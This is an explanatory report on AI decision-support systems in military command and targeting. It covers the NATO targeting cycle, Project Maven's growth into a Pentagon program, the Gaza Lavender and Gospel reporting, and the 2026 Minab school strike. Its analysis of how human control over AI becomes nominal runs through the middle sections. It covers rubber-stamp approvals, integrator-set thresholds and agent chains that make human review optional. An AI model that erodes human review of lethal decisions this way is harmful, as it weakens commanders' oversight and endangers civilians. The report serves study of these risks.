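# Military AI in the chain of command: integration, human understanding and control

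## What does it mean to put AI into a military decision process?

Military AI in the chain of command is software that helps a headquarters decide what to do. It sorts intelligence, proposes targets and drafts plans, and an officer then accepts or rejects the result. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) traces a shift in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza from AI inside single weapons to AI in the planning and command of whole operations. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* cites media reports that the Maven Smart System has helped American forces keep up a high pace of targeting. Targeting gets most of the attention because mistakes there kill people, but *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also lists uses in logistics,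 maintenance, conflict forecasting and wargaming.

Command and control means the people, procedures and systems through which a commander sets aims, directs forces and adjusts to events. The commander holds the authority, but a staff does most of the work. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, argue that military decisions have become too complex and fast-moving for any one person to understand, so commanders depend heavily on staff to process information, analyse it and recommend what to do. Putting AI into a decision process means giving some of that staff work to software, though the commander may still formally approve decisions in the same way as before.

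### One nomination, step by step

Targeting means choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the latest American edition open to the public, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) describe a cycle of six phases, some of which overlap in practice. The example below follows one nomination, a proposed target that nobody has yet approved. The target is a fictional warehouse that may hold rockets, beside a railway siding at the edge of a town. The procedure is mostly NATO's.

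The cycle begins with aims. The commander of the joint task force, the headquarters that runs the operation, decides what the targeting should achieve (here, fewer rockets landing on friendly positions) and works within target categories that the North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body, has approved. At this point the commander knows the campaign plan and the political limits but does not yet know about the warehouse. Software is little used at this stage so far. Blanchard and Bruun consider its use for setting aims more an aspiration than a fact, though they say AI-assisted wargames may influence aims indirectly.

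Intelligence analysts handle detection. They use images, intercepts and reports to decide which buildings, among thousands, to open a file on. There is usually more of this material than people can read, so detection is an obvious use for software. A program might compare weeks of satellite images, pick out a warehouse where covered trucks arrive only at night, and put it at the top of a queue. Analysts can examine the queue closely, but the buildings the program left out are much harder to check because nobody has a reason to look at them.

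Someone must then establish what the building is. NATO's basic standard for a target file covers identification, location, function, significance and description. For NATO, positive identification gives "reasonable certainty" that something is a valid military objective, and it has two components, function and location. A warehouse's location is easy to establish, but its function must be inferred, which software can do by comparing the truck movements with those at confirmed depots. (Blanchard and Bruun describe the same method applied to people: a system marks someone as a potential target because their daily pattern correlates with those of existing suspects.) If a targeting analyst decides the file is good enough to submit, the warehouse joins a list of candidates. Intelligence staff separately check the accuracy of the supporting intelligence, which NATO calls quality control.

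In the first part of the review, a Target Validation Board decides whether the warehouse fits the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources are credible. The commander or a delegate chairs the board, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. The warehouse may go on the target list, on a list of targets with restrictions, or on the no-strike list of protected objects. In the second part, planners match weapons to the warehouse and prepare a collateral damage estimate, which approximates the casualties and destruction the attack might inadvertently cause. Legal officers advise in both parts but do not make the decisions. Most of the people involved know the warehouse only from its file. Software can map nearby homes and power lines, propose a munition and calculate the damage estimate.

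The commander approves targets by signing a ranked list, which NATO treats as a formal order to the air, land and other component commands to engage the targets on it. The commander can also delegate the authority to approve a particular engagement to a more junior officer. The approver's knowledge of each target depends on the briefing. Under NATO's procedure, staff brief specific weapon options "if required", particularly where they cannot mitigate the collateral damage, so they may not discuss a routine target individually. Software can rank the list and write the summary that the approver reads.

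For the strike, the air command turns its share of the list into an air tasking order. A crew receives coordinates, a time, a weapon and any restrictions. The crew decides how to carry out the attack and may notice something at the site that headquarters missed. Software can track the target and pair it with an available aircraft.

All this describes deliberate targeting, in which the staff has time to plan for a target it already knows. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear or move during the current period of operations, usually 24 hours, and the staff has to complete any missing development, validation and ranking before the opportunity passes. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example. A targeting analyst is working through strike options when new intelligence shows the target preparing to leave. The analyst asks for options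 that use only the forces already on station, and the system returns one with a larger blast radius and a new collateral damage estimate. The officers and the military lawyer must weigh the target's escape against the added danger to civilians, using figures that the same software has just produced.

The last step is assessment, in which staff judge whether the attack had the intended effect and whether to do more. NATO also requires a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties. Staff rely on images and reports from after the attack, and software can compare pictures from before and after. If the warehouse held no rockets, the images will still show a flattened building and the file will still label it a "depot", so the mistake may enter the next round of the cycle as a success.

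### Decision support and autonomous weapons

At every strike in that account, a person acts between the software's output and the explosion, which makes the software an AI decision-support system. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes decision-support systems as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions. An autonomous weapon system does not need a person to act at that point. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also styled the Department of War since September 2025) defines it as a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises. Neither category requires AI. Some people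 count landmines as autonomous weapons, and decision-support software that follows hand-written rules is decades old.

The distinction matters partly because rules depend on it. The Pentagon directive that contains this definition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not cover software that only recommends. The two kinds of system also cause harm differently. Blanchard and Bruun observe that if an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it. The same mistake in a decision-support system does harm only when a person believes it and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore concentrate on limits that people set beforehand (types of target, area, duration) and on ways to intervene. With decision support,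 preventing harm depends much more on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) makes the general point that criticisms of one kind of military system do not always apply to another, and urges people to specify which system they mean.

The same machine can fall into either category. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the system detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it fires without waiting for the operator. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category can depend on its configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements rather than on its hardware.

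A person is usually described as "in the loop" if they must act before the system proceeds, and "on the loop" if the system proceeds unless they intervene. An operator watching over a Patriot battery in automatic mode is on the loop, so the battery carries on if the operator is distracted.

American doctrine may be moving from keeping a human in the loop towards having humans monitor actions that AI initiates. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, the Pentagon approved an unpublished revision of its targeting doctrine in April. The revision describes current practice as "human in the loop" and discusses future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible, since the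 passage on monitoring comes from a chapter about the future, but how much the official's assurance covers depends on which decisions count as critical. Unsettled terminology makes such statements harder to interpret. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely conflate the narrower terms as well.

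Both phrases also describe a single step rather than a whole operation. In the warehouse example, a person is in the loop at approval, but nobody is in the loop when the program reorders the analyst's queue overnight.

### What can change while the approver stays the same

If the same commander approves the warehouse as a target before and after the headquarters buys its software, the decision is formally unchanged, but the process behind it may have changed considerably.

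Someone has to decide which truck movements resemble a depot's, and how strong the resemblance must be to put them in the queue. An experienced analyst would once have judged that case by case. With software, much of the choice passes to the people who design and configure it, who are not in the chain of approval and may have made the choice months earlier in another country. Blanchard and Bruun note that decision-support systems, like autonomous weapons, can require decisions about general types of target as early as the design stage.

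AI also changes the conversations between commanders and their subordinates. Madison and colleagues describe two routines Army commanders use to check that an order has been understood. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they plan to carry out the mission, and the commander can correct them. These routines work because the person who did the thinking is there to answer questions. An officer can present a program's analysis just as fluently as their own, but when the commander asks "why this building?", the officer may have little to add to what is on the screen.

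AI can also change who knows what in the process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect planners to receive, along with a target, the nominating unit's reasoning about how striking it would produce the desired effect. An AI system might instead give them a ranked entry with a confidence level and links to its sources. That could be better or worse than the unit's reasoning, depending on whether anyone has worked out why the strike would have that effect. NATO separates quality control from validation, so two staffs examine the same target. If both read the same machine-written summary, their checks are barely independent.

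*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) uses a case study of reported Israeli practice to argue that systems often presented as mere aids now play a part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly hold that the software structures the choice before the human is involved.

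This is a fair description of the danger, but a human staff also shapes the commander's options, and not always well. In 2015 American forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Madison and colleagues attribute the strike to inadequate intelligence, poor communication and a failure to positively identify the target; they don't mention AI as a factor. Software that sifts intelligence for analysts might leave them more time for the checks that failed there. It is therefore useful to compare a staff that uses AI with one that doesn't, since both can make mistakes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accordingly recommends considering the person and the machine together, as a single system in a given context.

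### Control and comprehension

Control is the practical ability of responsible people to set limits on, refuse, correct or stop what a system contributes to, in time to make a difference. Comprehension is the user's working knowledge of what the system did, what it relied on and where it is likely to be wrong. The two are worth separating because a person can have either without the other. The phrase "meaningful human control", which different authors define differently, tends to combine them. Madison and colleagues trace the phrase partly to the premise that pressing a button because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, is not an acceptable level of control. However, the framework they use lists understanding how a system operates separately from being able to monitor its reliability and setting rules for its use.

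In the first of two hypothetical cases, the warehouse discussed earlier holds seed potatoes. A major on the night shift can remove any entry from the list with one click, and her superiors would back her. Her screen shows a roof, the words "probable rocket storage" and a confidence of 91 per cent. The developers trained the program on a region where farmers do not move crops at night. Nothing on the screen tells her this, and the potato store looks just like the genuine depots she approved last week. She has enough control to stop the strike but no way to tell that she should, so she approves it.

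In another headquarters, an analyst has watched the same district for a year. He recognises the farm cooperative's trucks and knows that the program misclassifies harvest traffic as resupply. At ten past three in the morning, he finds the warehouse on the target list, after the commander has approved it and with the aircraft eight minutes away. His software has a comment box, but only the day shift reads it. He has no authority to halt the mission and no way to contact anyone who does. The strike goes ahead even though he fully understands the error.

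The major and the analyst need mostly different remedies. Better training or a more informative display might help the major, who already has a stop button. The analyst needs more than eight minutes, a telephone and some authority.

Psychologists have terms for some of what might happen in the major's mind. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice, or on the absence of advice, more than the system's accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject correct automated advice. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

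In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC insists that the outputs of such systems must support human decisions, not hinder or replace them. An approval on file is the easiest thing to offer as proof. Both headquarters have one, showing that an officer with the proper authority considered the nomination and approved it. But a headquarters where the approver understood the case for striking the building and was free to refuse would have exactly the same record. It is therefore unclear whether a human approval is evidence of human control.

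## How do AI systems become part of a headquarters' work?

The best-documented case is Project Maven, which Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone surveillance video. Drones were recording far more footage than analysts could watch. People drew boxes around objects in a large number of images and labeled them. A program trained on those examples could then mark objects in new footage, and an analyst could start with the parts where it had found something.

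This was far removed from command, but someone still had to write the list of labels. A program with only the labels "truck" and "military truck" will give a grain lorry one or the other, and that label determines whether the lorry appears when analysts later search for military trucks.

Google was the first technology partner. It withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Palantir expanded the work into a full command-and-control platform, the Maven Smart System, in which recognising objects in video is only one function.

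### What the Maven Smart System shows, and what people still do

According to Tom's Hardware's summary of Palantir's public demonstrations, Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors, intercepted signals and location data. The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* also lists troop records and the state of supplies. Pentagon officials estimate that the system takes in about six million pages of text a day, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

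The user sees a digital map. In the demonstrations, yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. A function called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes which aircraft or other weapon, and which munition, to assign to each target. The warehouse from the previous section would appear as a yellow box beside the railway. An analyst could use the same program to open the images on which the box is based, look at the proposed weapon and later check the result of the strike. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley: Pentagon Finding More Uses for Maven* describes this single interface as a main feature of the system.

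Integration probably saves a great deal of time. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at a demonstration in March 2026 that the steps he had just shown once took hours. Some of that time was spent moving information between systems, which is dull and causes errors. But a sergeant who retypes a set of coordinates also reads them, and may notice that they fall on a school. A headquarters that removes the retyping loses this check unless it deliberately adds another.

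Palantir says its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax. In the targeting cycle, this means people still set the aims, validate the target, give legal advice, sign the list and carry out the strike. Palantir's assurance covers less of the detection and sorting that come first.

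AI may also produce some reports on its own. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth directs the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the Pentagon and the intelligence services. Tom's Hardware quotes his forecast that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders one kind of intelligence report that was "100 percent machine-generated", with no people involved in preparing or distributing it.

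### The 18th Airborne Corps and the comparison with Iraq

Much of Maven's development as a headquarters tool took place with the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. From 2020, the corps ran exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which its staff used Maven to find targets and pass them to the units that would fire. Developers worked alongside the soldiers and changed the software in response to their complaints.

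The best-known claim about Maven comes from this period. CSET reported in a 2024 case study that the corps, using about 20 people, had matched the output of the targeting cell of some 2,000 in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Tom's Hardware repeats the figures with the word "reportedly", which seems right, because nobody compared the two cells on the same targets.

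Even if the figures are accurate, they measure how much work a cell got through, not how many nominations were wrong or how many of those errors somebody caught. They also don't separate the contribution of AI from that of sensors and networks, which improved a good deal between 2003 and 2020. And a count of 20 people in the room omits those who work elsewhere, such as the labellers who prepared the training images and the engineers who keep the data flowing. Some of the missing 1,980 jobs disappeared, but others may have moved to places the commander does not see.

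Output is a poor guide to how carefully people review recommendations. Whitworth has said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If 20 people divided these equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation. If two people had to check each one independently, as NATO's separation of quality control from validation implies, each check could last only 36 seconds. There is no evidence that the corps worked at this rate. A cell could take a small share of the recommendations and examine them thoroughly, and software that removes clerical work might leave 20 people with more time to think than their predecessors had. The comparison with Iraq is consistent with either a rushed cell or a thorough one.

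### From trials to a program of record

Maven moved out of the trials unevenly. In October 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reported that Congress was holding up an earlier transition while the Pentagon divided the project among several offices. The larger expansion came with a five-year contract in May 2024. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the contract extended the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as transport. A year later, the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling from $480 million to $1.3 billion.

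Every combatant command was using the Maven Smart System by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran began (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 active users in March, so the figures are probably based on different definitions of a user. The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves, on 1 October. *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported in November that the Coast Guard also plans to adopt it.

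On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of the fiscal year, 30 September. A program of record is an acquisition programme with an established place in the defence budget. Feinberg's memo also ordered that oversight move from Whitworth's agency to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office within 30 days, and made the Army responsible for future contracts with Palantir.

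Whether the Pentagon met the deadline is uncertain. In April, DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) presented the schedule as ambitious. On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, Harper's account of the Mazol speech still described the change as something Feinberg had directed. On 8 October, *Palantir Technologies* (Prior, 2026), an item for investors in the Foreign Policy Journal, stated that the Pentagon had made the designation, but gave no source. The Pentagon may well have done so, since the order was clear and there is no sign that anyone withdrew it, but one unsourced item is not enough to establish it.

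The most direct effect of program-of-record status is on funding. Maven gets its own funding line and a place in the Future Years Defense Program, the Pentagon's multi-year spending plan, as DefenseScoop (2026) explains. Congress still has to provide the money. In November 2026 it had not passed defence funding for fiscal 2027, and the government was running on a stopgap due to expire on 11 December, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. The size of the request is unclear. ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* gives that sum for five years, including a network linking Maven's data to weapons, while Puresource News reports more than $1.5 billion for wider access to Maven in the fiscal 2027 budget. The two figures may cover different things.

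A dedicated budget line can pay for training and testing. It may also improve oversight, because legislators can find and question it more easily than money spread across experimental accounts. However, a former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon was not being transparent about how it was using the system.

The Defense Department most likely owns Maven's data and the connections to it, and pays Palantir to use the company's underlying software. This would explain an apparent conflict in a Marine Corps message of October 2026, relayed by The Vanguard USA. The message calls Maven government-owned and contractor-operated, with data and interfaces that belong to the department, but it also announces a licence, which an owner does not normally need. Feinberg's memo changed who supervises Maven and who signs the contracts, but nothing reported about it suggests that ownership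 of Palantir's code changed.

Headquarters come to depend on AI systems mostly through daily use. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to Stanley, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The Marines now file situation reports through a Maven application instead of manually. A headquarters could in principle go back to the older methods, but after a few rotations of staff it may have nobody who has practised them.

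Palantir integrated Claude, Anthropic's language model, into Maven. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let Claude power fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Analysts cited by Tom's Hardware estimated that removing Claude from classified networks could take up to 18 months. Replacing Maven itself would presumably be harder than removing this one component.

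### The people who fit the system to the work

After a headquarters licenses an AI system, somebody still has to connect the local data, decide who may see what, rewrite the staff's procedures and teach people to interpret what the system shows them. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, call the people who do this integrators, and distinguish them from the developers who create a system and the users who work with it. Occasionally one person belongs to more than one of these groups. Integrators may be project managers, interface designers, human-factors specialists, lawyers or systems engineers.

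Integrators tell developers how the headquarters works, so that the software suits its real use. They also have to make sure that users understand what the system displays and can question it. In the 2025 preprint of the same paper, Müller and colleagues describe how integration should proceed. Integrators join the first discussions, when political and military leaders are still deciding what problem they want to solve, and can warn them if an idea is not feasible. Developers, integrators and users then write the specification together and cooperate on the data. After testing, the integrators connect the model to the existing decision process, and users learn to interpret its results. Maintenance continues for as long as the system runs, and there are plans for what to do if it has to be shut down.

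The Marine Corps has made part of this role official by telling commands to name a Maven implementation lead. The order of events differed slightly from the ideal, because the wider licence took effect on 1 October and the message announcing it said an updated implementation plan would be issued separately. Stanley said that operational units "reconstruct" the existing process around the software, so much of the integration seems to happen inside the units after delivery.

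Müller and colleagues write about decisions to go to war, drawing on historical examples and argument rather than observation of a headquarters. In one example, the Japanese navy reused codewords in 1942, which helped American codebreakers discover the plan to attack Midway. They attribute this to poor integration, including poor training of users. That is plausible, but in hindsight almost any user's mistake can be called a failure of integration. Their account of how AI differs from codes is more convincing. A navy knows what it wants from a code and can find out that the code has failed, but leaders who want "the right advice" about starting a war cannot check what would have happened had they decided otherwise. Targeting falls between these cases, because a headquarters could check whether a targeted warehouse held rockets but may never do so.

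In targeting, the argument applies most clearly to the settings that integrators choose, and thresholds are the simplest case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software scores 2,000 buildings in the district around the warehouse, and 40 of them hold rockets. With the threshold at 60 out of 100, it flags 36 of the 40 depots, along with 64 harmless buildings that analysts must also review. Raising the threshold to 85 reduces the number of harmless buildings flagged to 17 but increases the number of missed depots from four to 12.

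The choice between these settings depends on how many rockets the commander will accept landing on friendly positions in order to reduce the number of potato stores that might be bombed. No technical fact makes one setting correct. Making such choices is the commander's job, within the limits set by the rules of engagement. But if the software arrives with the threshold at 85 and nobody mentions it, an engineer has made the choice, possibly without realizing it.

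The order in which the software lists buildings has a similar effect. If analysts can examine only 30 of the 100 flagged buildings in a shift, sorting by confidence means they examine the ones the software identified with the most confidence. They leave the doubtful ones, where an experienced analyst could add most, for the next day. Sorting by the number of homes nearby would instead direct their attention to the risk to residents.

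The data feeds connected to an AI system determine what the staff can learn from it. If an integrator connects the register of farm cooperatives, analysts have a chance to explain trucks that move at night. If the no-strike list updates only once a week, a clinic that opens on Tuesday may not be outlined in blue until the following Monday. Until then, an officer will see an ordinary roof on a map that looks as complete as it would with the clinic marked.

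Operating procedures can favour one answer over another. If accepting a nomination takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation, a tired officer has a reason to accept. Requiring the explanation for acceptances instead would slow the cell down, which the commander may or may not want. The procedure also determines who, if anyone, can pause a faulty feed at night.

A commander can regain control of these decisions by asking what the settings are and approving them under their own name. Little public information exists about how Maven's settings are chosen, so none of this is evidence of a fault in a particular headquarters. It does suggest that a review which interviews only the programmer and the approving officer will miss other people who shaped the decision. Müller and colleagues observe that people commonly blame failures on either "design faults" or "user error", but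 neither phrase describes a threshold that worked as designed but was wrong for the district, and that the user never saw.

### Agent Network

Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 listed Agent Network among seven priority projects for the fiscal year. Tom's Hardware describes the project's purpose as "AI-driven kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. An AI agent is a program that carries out several steps towards a goal it has been given, often by operating other software, without waiting for a person to start each step.

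In Palantir's demonstration of Maven, the user moves a case from one step to the next. An analyst opens the yellow box, decides that it deserves a file, and asks for weapon options. In a network of agents, one program might detect the trucks and open the file, another might gather images, a third might match a munition, and a fourth might write the summary for the commander. The commander could still approve the strike, but human review at three or four earlier points would have become optional, and the integrators would also have to decide whether to keep it. If the first agent misclassified the trucks and each later agent relied on the previous result, the error could reach the commander in a well-written summary, with a suitable munition already selected.

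How much of this exists is unclear. The strategy shows that the network is intended and is a priority, but not which steps agents would perform alone, which would need a person's approval, or whether any headquarters has used the network in operations.

### NATO, Ukraine, Russia and China

NATO bought a version of Maven in March 2025 for its operational command. Poland has since signed a five-year agreement, worth about $300 million, to provide the system to every branch of its armed forces under the name Saturn. TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* reports that three years of testing, talks and exercises preceded the agreement. Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said that the keys, servers and information would be exclusively in Polish hands. That addresses the danger that a foreign company or government could read Polish data, but it does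 less to reduce Poland's reliance on Palantir for updates and repairs. Allies that share a supplier may also share its errors.

Ukraine's Delta developed from the bottom up. Aerorozvidka, a group of volunteers and soldiers, began the work after Russia's first invasion in 2014, and the government formally adopted the system in 2023. Soldiers open it in a browser and see reports from drones, satellites and other units on a common map. Its early developers and users were often close colleagues, or the same people, so there was less need for integrators to connect them. That advantage presumably shrinks as the system spreads through a large army.

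Russia has been developing Svod to give commanders a similar common picture, but there is little independent evidence of how well it works. Tom's Hardware also cites an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, which found that Russian forces were striking about 300 targets a day in Ukraine with unmanned systems and feeding data to the AI platforms Platform-GNS and Avtomat.

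The best evidence on China comes from procurement requests. CSET researchers reviewed thousands of them from the People's Liberation Army and found requests for AI decision-support systems and for AI to counter American naval forces, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of their February 2026 report. These requests are good evidence of what Chinese units want to buy, but much weaker evidence of what their staffs use.

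## What is known from wars in which AI supported targeting?

Israel's campaign in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and the American campaign against Iran in 2026 give some evidence of how armed forces use AI to support targeting. Most of what the public knows about the work inside either headquarters comes from anonymous sources who spoke to journalists. The Israeli military denies the most serious claims, and the Pentagon has not released its inquiry into its worst known error.

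### Israel in Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military acknowledges using the Gospel, a system that recommends targets such as buildings. It said on its website in November 2023 that the Gospel extracts intelligence automatically and gives an analyst a recommendation, which should ideally match what the analyst identifies independently. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that a targeting machine had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza during the war of May 2021, whereas the military had previously found about 50 a year. These are the military's own claims about speed, and they don't show how many of the targets were sound.

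The Lavender program marks people as suspected militants. *'Lavender'* (Yuval Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the program scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a man Lavender had marked entered his family home, where the air force could then bomb him.

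One of the six officers described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and adding nothing except a stamp of approval. This account covers only that officer's own work, but commentators have often repeated it as though it were an average for the whole force.

The Israeli military rejected the account in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the legal definitions. The two sides agree that the system exists and that analysts use it, but disagree about whether it predicts who is a militant. Their accounts of the checking may conflict less than they seem to, because the military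 described what analysts are required to do and the officer described what they did.

Later reporting put more weight on the Israeli military's rules for strikes. In the New York Times article *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, Kingsley, Odenheimer and colleagues (2024) described an order the military issued within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October. The order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians, and allowed attacks on thousands of lower-ranking fighters. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had acted lawfully.

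Abraham's article had already reported some of this, though the 20-second figure drew more attention. His sources said that the military approved the use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system about 90 per cent accurate. They also said commanders accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior fighter.

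Even if the officer who spent 20 seconds was an exception and everyone else read each file with care, the strikes might have looked much the same. This is because the reported rules allowed an analyst to go ahead after confirming that a man was a junior fighter and counting 15 neighbours in his building.

The reports describe an organisation that was not firmly in control, even though commanders chose the rules. One of Abraham's sources said that on days with too few targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold because they were under pressure to find more. If that is right, the threshold had stopped working as a limit, because officers lowered it when they needed more targets. If commanders did understand how many people would die under their settings and chose them anyway, the main objection is to that choice, on legal and moral grounds.

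At the accepted accuracy rate of 90 per cent, 100 of every 1,000 people marked are wrongly marked. The procedure that Abraham's sources described did not reliably make anyone responsible for finding out which 100. The errors were probably not spread evenly. According to the same sources, Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives, whose patterns of communication resembled those of fighters. Junior officers could not fix these problems by being careful, because they had no authority to raise the threshold or lower the number of permitted deaths. If this account is accurate, control failed at the level of the organisation, which relaxed its limits without a reliable way of learning the consequences.

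### Operation Epic Fury

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon calls its campaign Operation Epic Fury. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) cite a March Washington Post report that Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They put the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also cite Pentagon data, which the trade publication Breaking Defense reported in May, for a total of 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

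The first of these figures counts targets generated, but a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), states that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If both statements are exact, the staff struck nearly everything the software proposed. More likely, the two reports describe the same count in different words.

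The word "generate" may also overstate what the software did. At least one of the first day's targets had been in American databases for years before anyone loaded it into Maven, so in that case the system was sorting an existing record. It is unclear how much of the ranking came from Claude and how much from Maven's other functions.

Over the 38 days, strikes averaged about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's rate. Kane and Chaudhry also cite the book *Project Maven* for a rate of 5,000 targets a day, which is so far above the campaign's average that it must be a peak or a capacity.

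### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to the Los Angeles Times, they killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, in the American military's deadliest targeting error for children this century. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relays the most detailed count, by the prosecutor in Minab, which lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Many reports described the school as a girls' school, but 73 of the 120 pupils killed were boys.

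Other totals are higher. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. But *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 deaths across all ages, so the figure of 168 children may originally have been a count of all the dead.

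The missiles were almost certainly American. *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* (Zee News) reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. By 11 March a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, according to an official who was not authorised to speak, cited in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026). President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible, and said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

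The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. Its findings reached Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. An official told CNN that the delay since then was because the inquiry needed to look further, as the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, had told some Pentagon staff of plans to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was still going on.

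On 22 November, after the elections, the Russian site 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), relaying The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not stated the causes of the strike. The source is second-hand, but its account is consistent with the earlier delays. Congress may require the Pentagon to hand over the final report. The House committee's draft defence bill would set a deadline of 30 days after the report's completion, but that period would start only when the Pentagon calls the report complete.

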